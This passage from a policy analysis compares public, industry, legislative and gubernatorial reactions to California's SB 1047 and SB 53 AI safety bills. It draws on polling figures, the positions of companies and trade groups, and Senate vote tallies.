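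Republicans were more likely to accept the industry's arguments. In July, 28 per cent of Republicans agreed most with SB 1047's opponents, nearly twice the share of tech workers. On the question about regulatory leadership, 29 per cent of Republicans wanted to avoid harsh rules, compared with 11 per cent of Democrats. A milder bill meant to win over sceptics would therefore have had more support to gain among Republican voters than among tech workers.

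Neither group's view of the 2025 bills is known. Shelter gives Beacon's results by party, region and race, but not by occupation, and reports no question about opponents' arguments. The closest evidence from 2025 is TechEquity's survey. Even the Market Optimists in that survey preferred strong laws to trusting companies, but it does not seem to have covered published safety plans.

### How many voters a milder bill could win

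The 2024 results on separate provisions suggest that SB 53's changes would have had mixed effects on Republicans' views. The bill dropped the new agency, the idea they liked least, but also dropped liability and compulsory testing, which most of them supported.

Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it, so Republicans who objected mainly to the division already had less reason to oppose the earlier bill.

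The answers to the question about strictness give a rough upper limit on the support that milder rules could have added. In AIPI's July poll, 14 per cent of voters and 23 per cent of Republicans called SB 1047 too aggressive. If none of them already supported the bill and a milder version had won over all of them, support would have risen from 59 to 73 per cent overall and from 44 to 67 per cent among Republicans.

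Those assumptions are generous, because some people who thought the bill too aggressive probably opposed any state regulation of AI. A milder bill could also have lost some supporters, since 25 per cent of voters and 23 per cent of Republicans thought SB 1047 was not aggressive enough. Most of them would presumably still have preferred a weak law to none, but some might have lost interest in the bill.

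The limit is not strict, because about a fifth of voters were unsure about SB 1047, and a simpler bill might have appealed to them even if they did not think the original was too aggressive. But when the AI Policy Institute presented reasons for each side in early August, still only 23 per cent of voters wanted a less strict bill. Based on the polling, Wiener had little reason to expect that weakening the bill would greatly increase public support.

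### Companies and trade groups

Anthropic's change of position is easier to connect to the bill's design, because the company explained the change. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out SB 1047's advantages and disadvantages in an August 2024 letter to Newsom without endorsing the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The amendments had already met some of the company's objections. But Amodei was still concerned that a state agency could set binding requirements for private auditors, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

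Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the bill's final amendments. Amodei told KQED (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise testing rules could quickly become outdated. In its letter of support for SB 53, the company drew the same distinction, praising the use of disclosure instead of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates."

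Ease of compliance probably mattered too. Anthropic already published a safety policy and reports on its models, so SB 53 would require little new work from it while holding competitors to similar practices. Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from cutting back on safety disclosures to compete. Amodei also told KQED that the bill could go further, so the company's earlier reservations were about particular requirements rather than regulation in general.

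OpenAI's position changed less. It opposed SB 1047 even after the August 2024 amendments, arguing that frontier models should be regulated federally. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a similar European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, does not list OpenAI among the bill's registered supporters or opponents. The company's opposition may have softened, or it may only have preferred to lobby less visibly.

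Several trade groups continued to oppose SB 53 after Wiener made large concessions to address their concerns. He removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet were opposed unless Wiener amended the bill further.

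The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The last three had clearly read the new text, though, because their joint letter discussed it. They welcomed the improvements but objected to:

- fines of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error, with no period in which to correct it;
- a 15-day deadline for incident reports, which might expire before a company knew all the facts;
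- frequent reports to the state on internal risks, which hackers or foreign governments might obtain;
- special whistleblower rules for one industry.

They also complained that SB 53 left out small developers, which might build dangerous models too. A year earlier, the Chamber had promoted a poll that warned voters about fines on small startups. In the letter, the groups describe their concern as consistent with their position on SB 1047, and one can coherently argue for basing duties on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. Still, changing a bill's size threshold could hardly have satisfied both complaints.

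Opponents of New York's RAISE Act objected to the features that SB 53 lacked. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, nine signatories criticized an early draft of the bill for requiring yearly audits, which they thought would be especially hard on new companies. They argued that developers could not foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model and should not be liable for it. They also called the bill premature and feared that New York would become the country's regulator in practice.

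Two of those signatories, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, were also listed as opponents of SB 53, which had neither audits nor liability for harm. Removing the provisions they criticised changed their arguments but did not win their support. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored SB 53, told Transformer that some critics were "just never going to be happy". He had an interest in presenting them as unreasonable, but his view is consistent with the registered positions of at least the Chamber of Progress, which opposed all three bills.

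SB 53's early history is one sign that trade groups would accept a sufficiently narrow bill. The first version covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. An early Senate committee analysis, reproduced by CalMatters' Digital Democracy, a site that tracks California legislation, lists no opposition to that version. Opponents registered only after Wiener added the transparency requirements.

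### Legislators and governors

The final Senate votes on the two California bills were almost identical. Senators approved SB 1047 by 30 to 9 (77 per cent of votes cast), according to the California Legislature, and SB 53 by 29 to 8 (78 per cent), according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The totals are not broken down by party, but Republicans held about ten of the chamber's 40 seats, so most of the votes against were probably theirs.

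Both bills had faced almost no opposition in their first Senate votes:

| Bill | First Senate vote | Final Senate vote | Main changes in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 32–1 | 30–9 | Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and limited fines |
| SB 53 | 37–0 | 29–8 | Wiener added transparency requirements, then reduced them |

Opposition to SB 1047 grew after Wiener softened it, which suggests that senators were not responding mainly to how strict the bills were. The lobbying campaign and the greater attention bills get near the end of a session probably mattered more.

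Republican legislators were also more opposed than polls of Republican voters would suggest. AIPI's poll with Ball found 53 per cent of Republicans in favour of SB 1047 two weeks after the final votes. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16, with at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voting for it. Most of their Republican colleagues either disagreed with those voters or gave more weight to business groups, party leaders or their own judgement of the bill.

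The narrower design seems to have mattered most to the governors. Both legislatures passed broader bills, but Newsom vetoed California's and Hochul insisted on rewriting New York's.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 only partly explain why he signed SB 53. He objected that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and places its main duties on even fewer companies. But he had also objected to SB 1047's "stringent standards", and SB 53 lets developers write their own. It also drew on recommendations from experts he had chosen.
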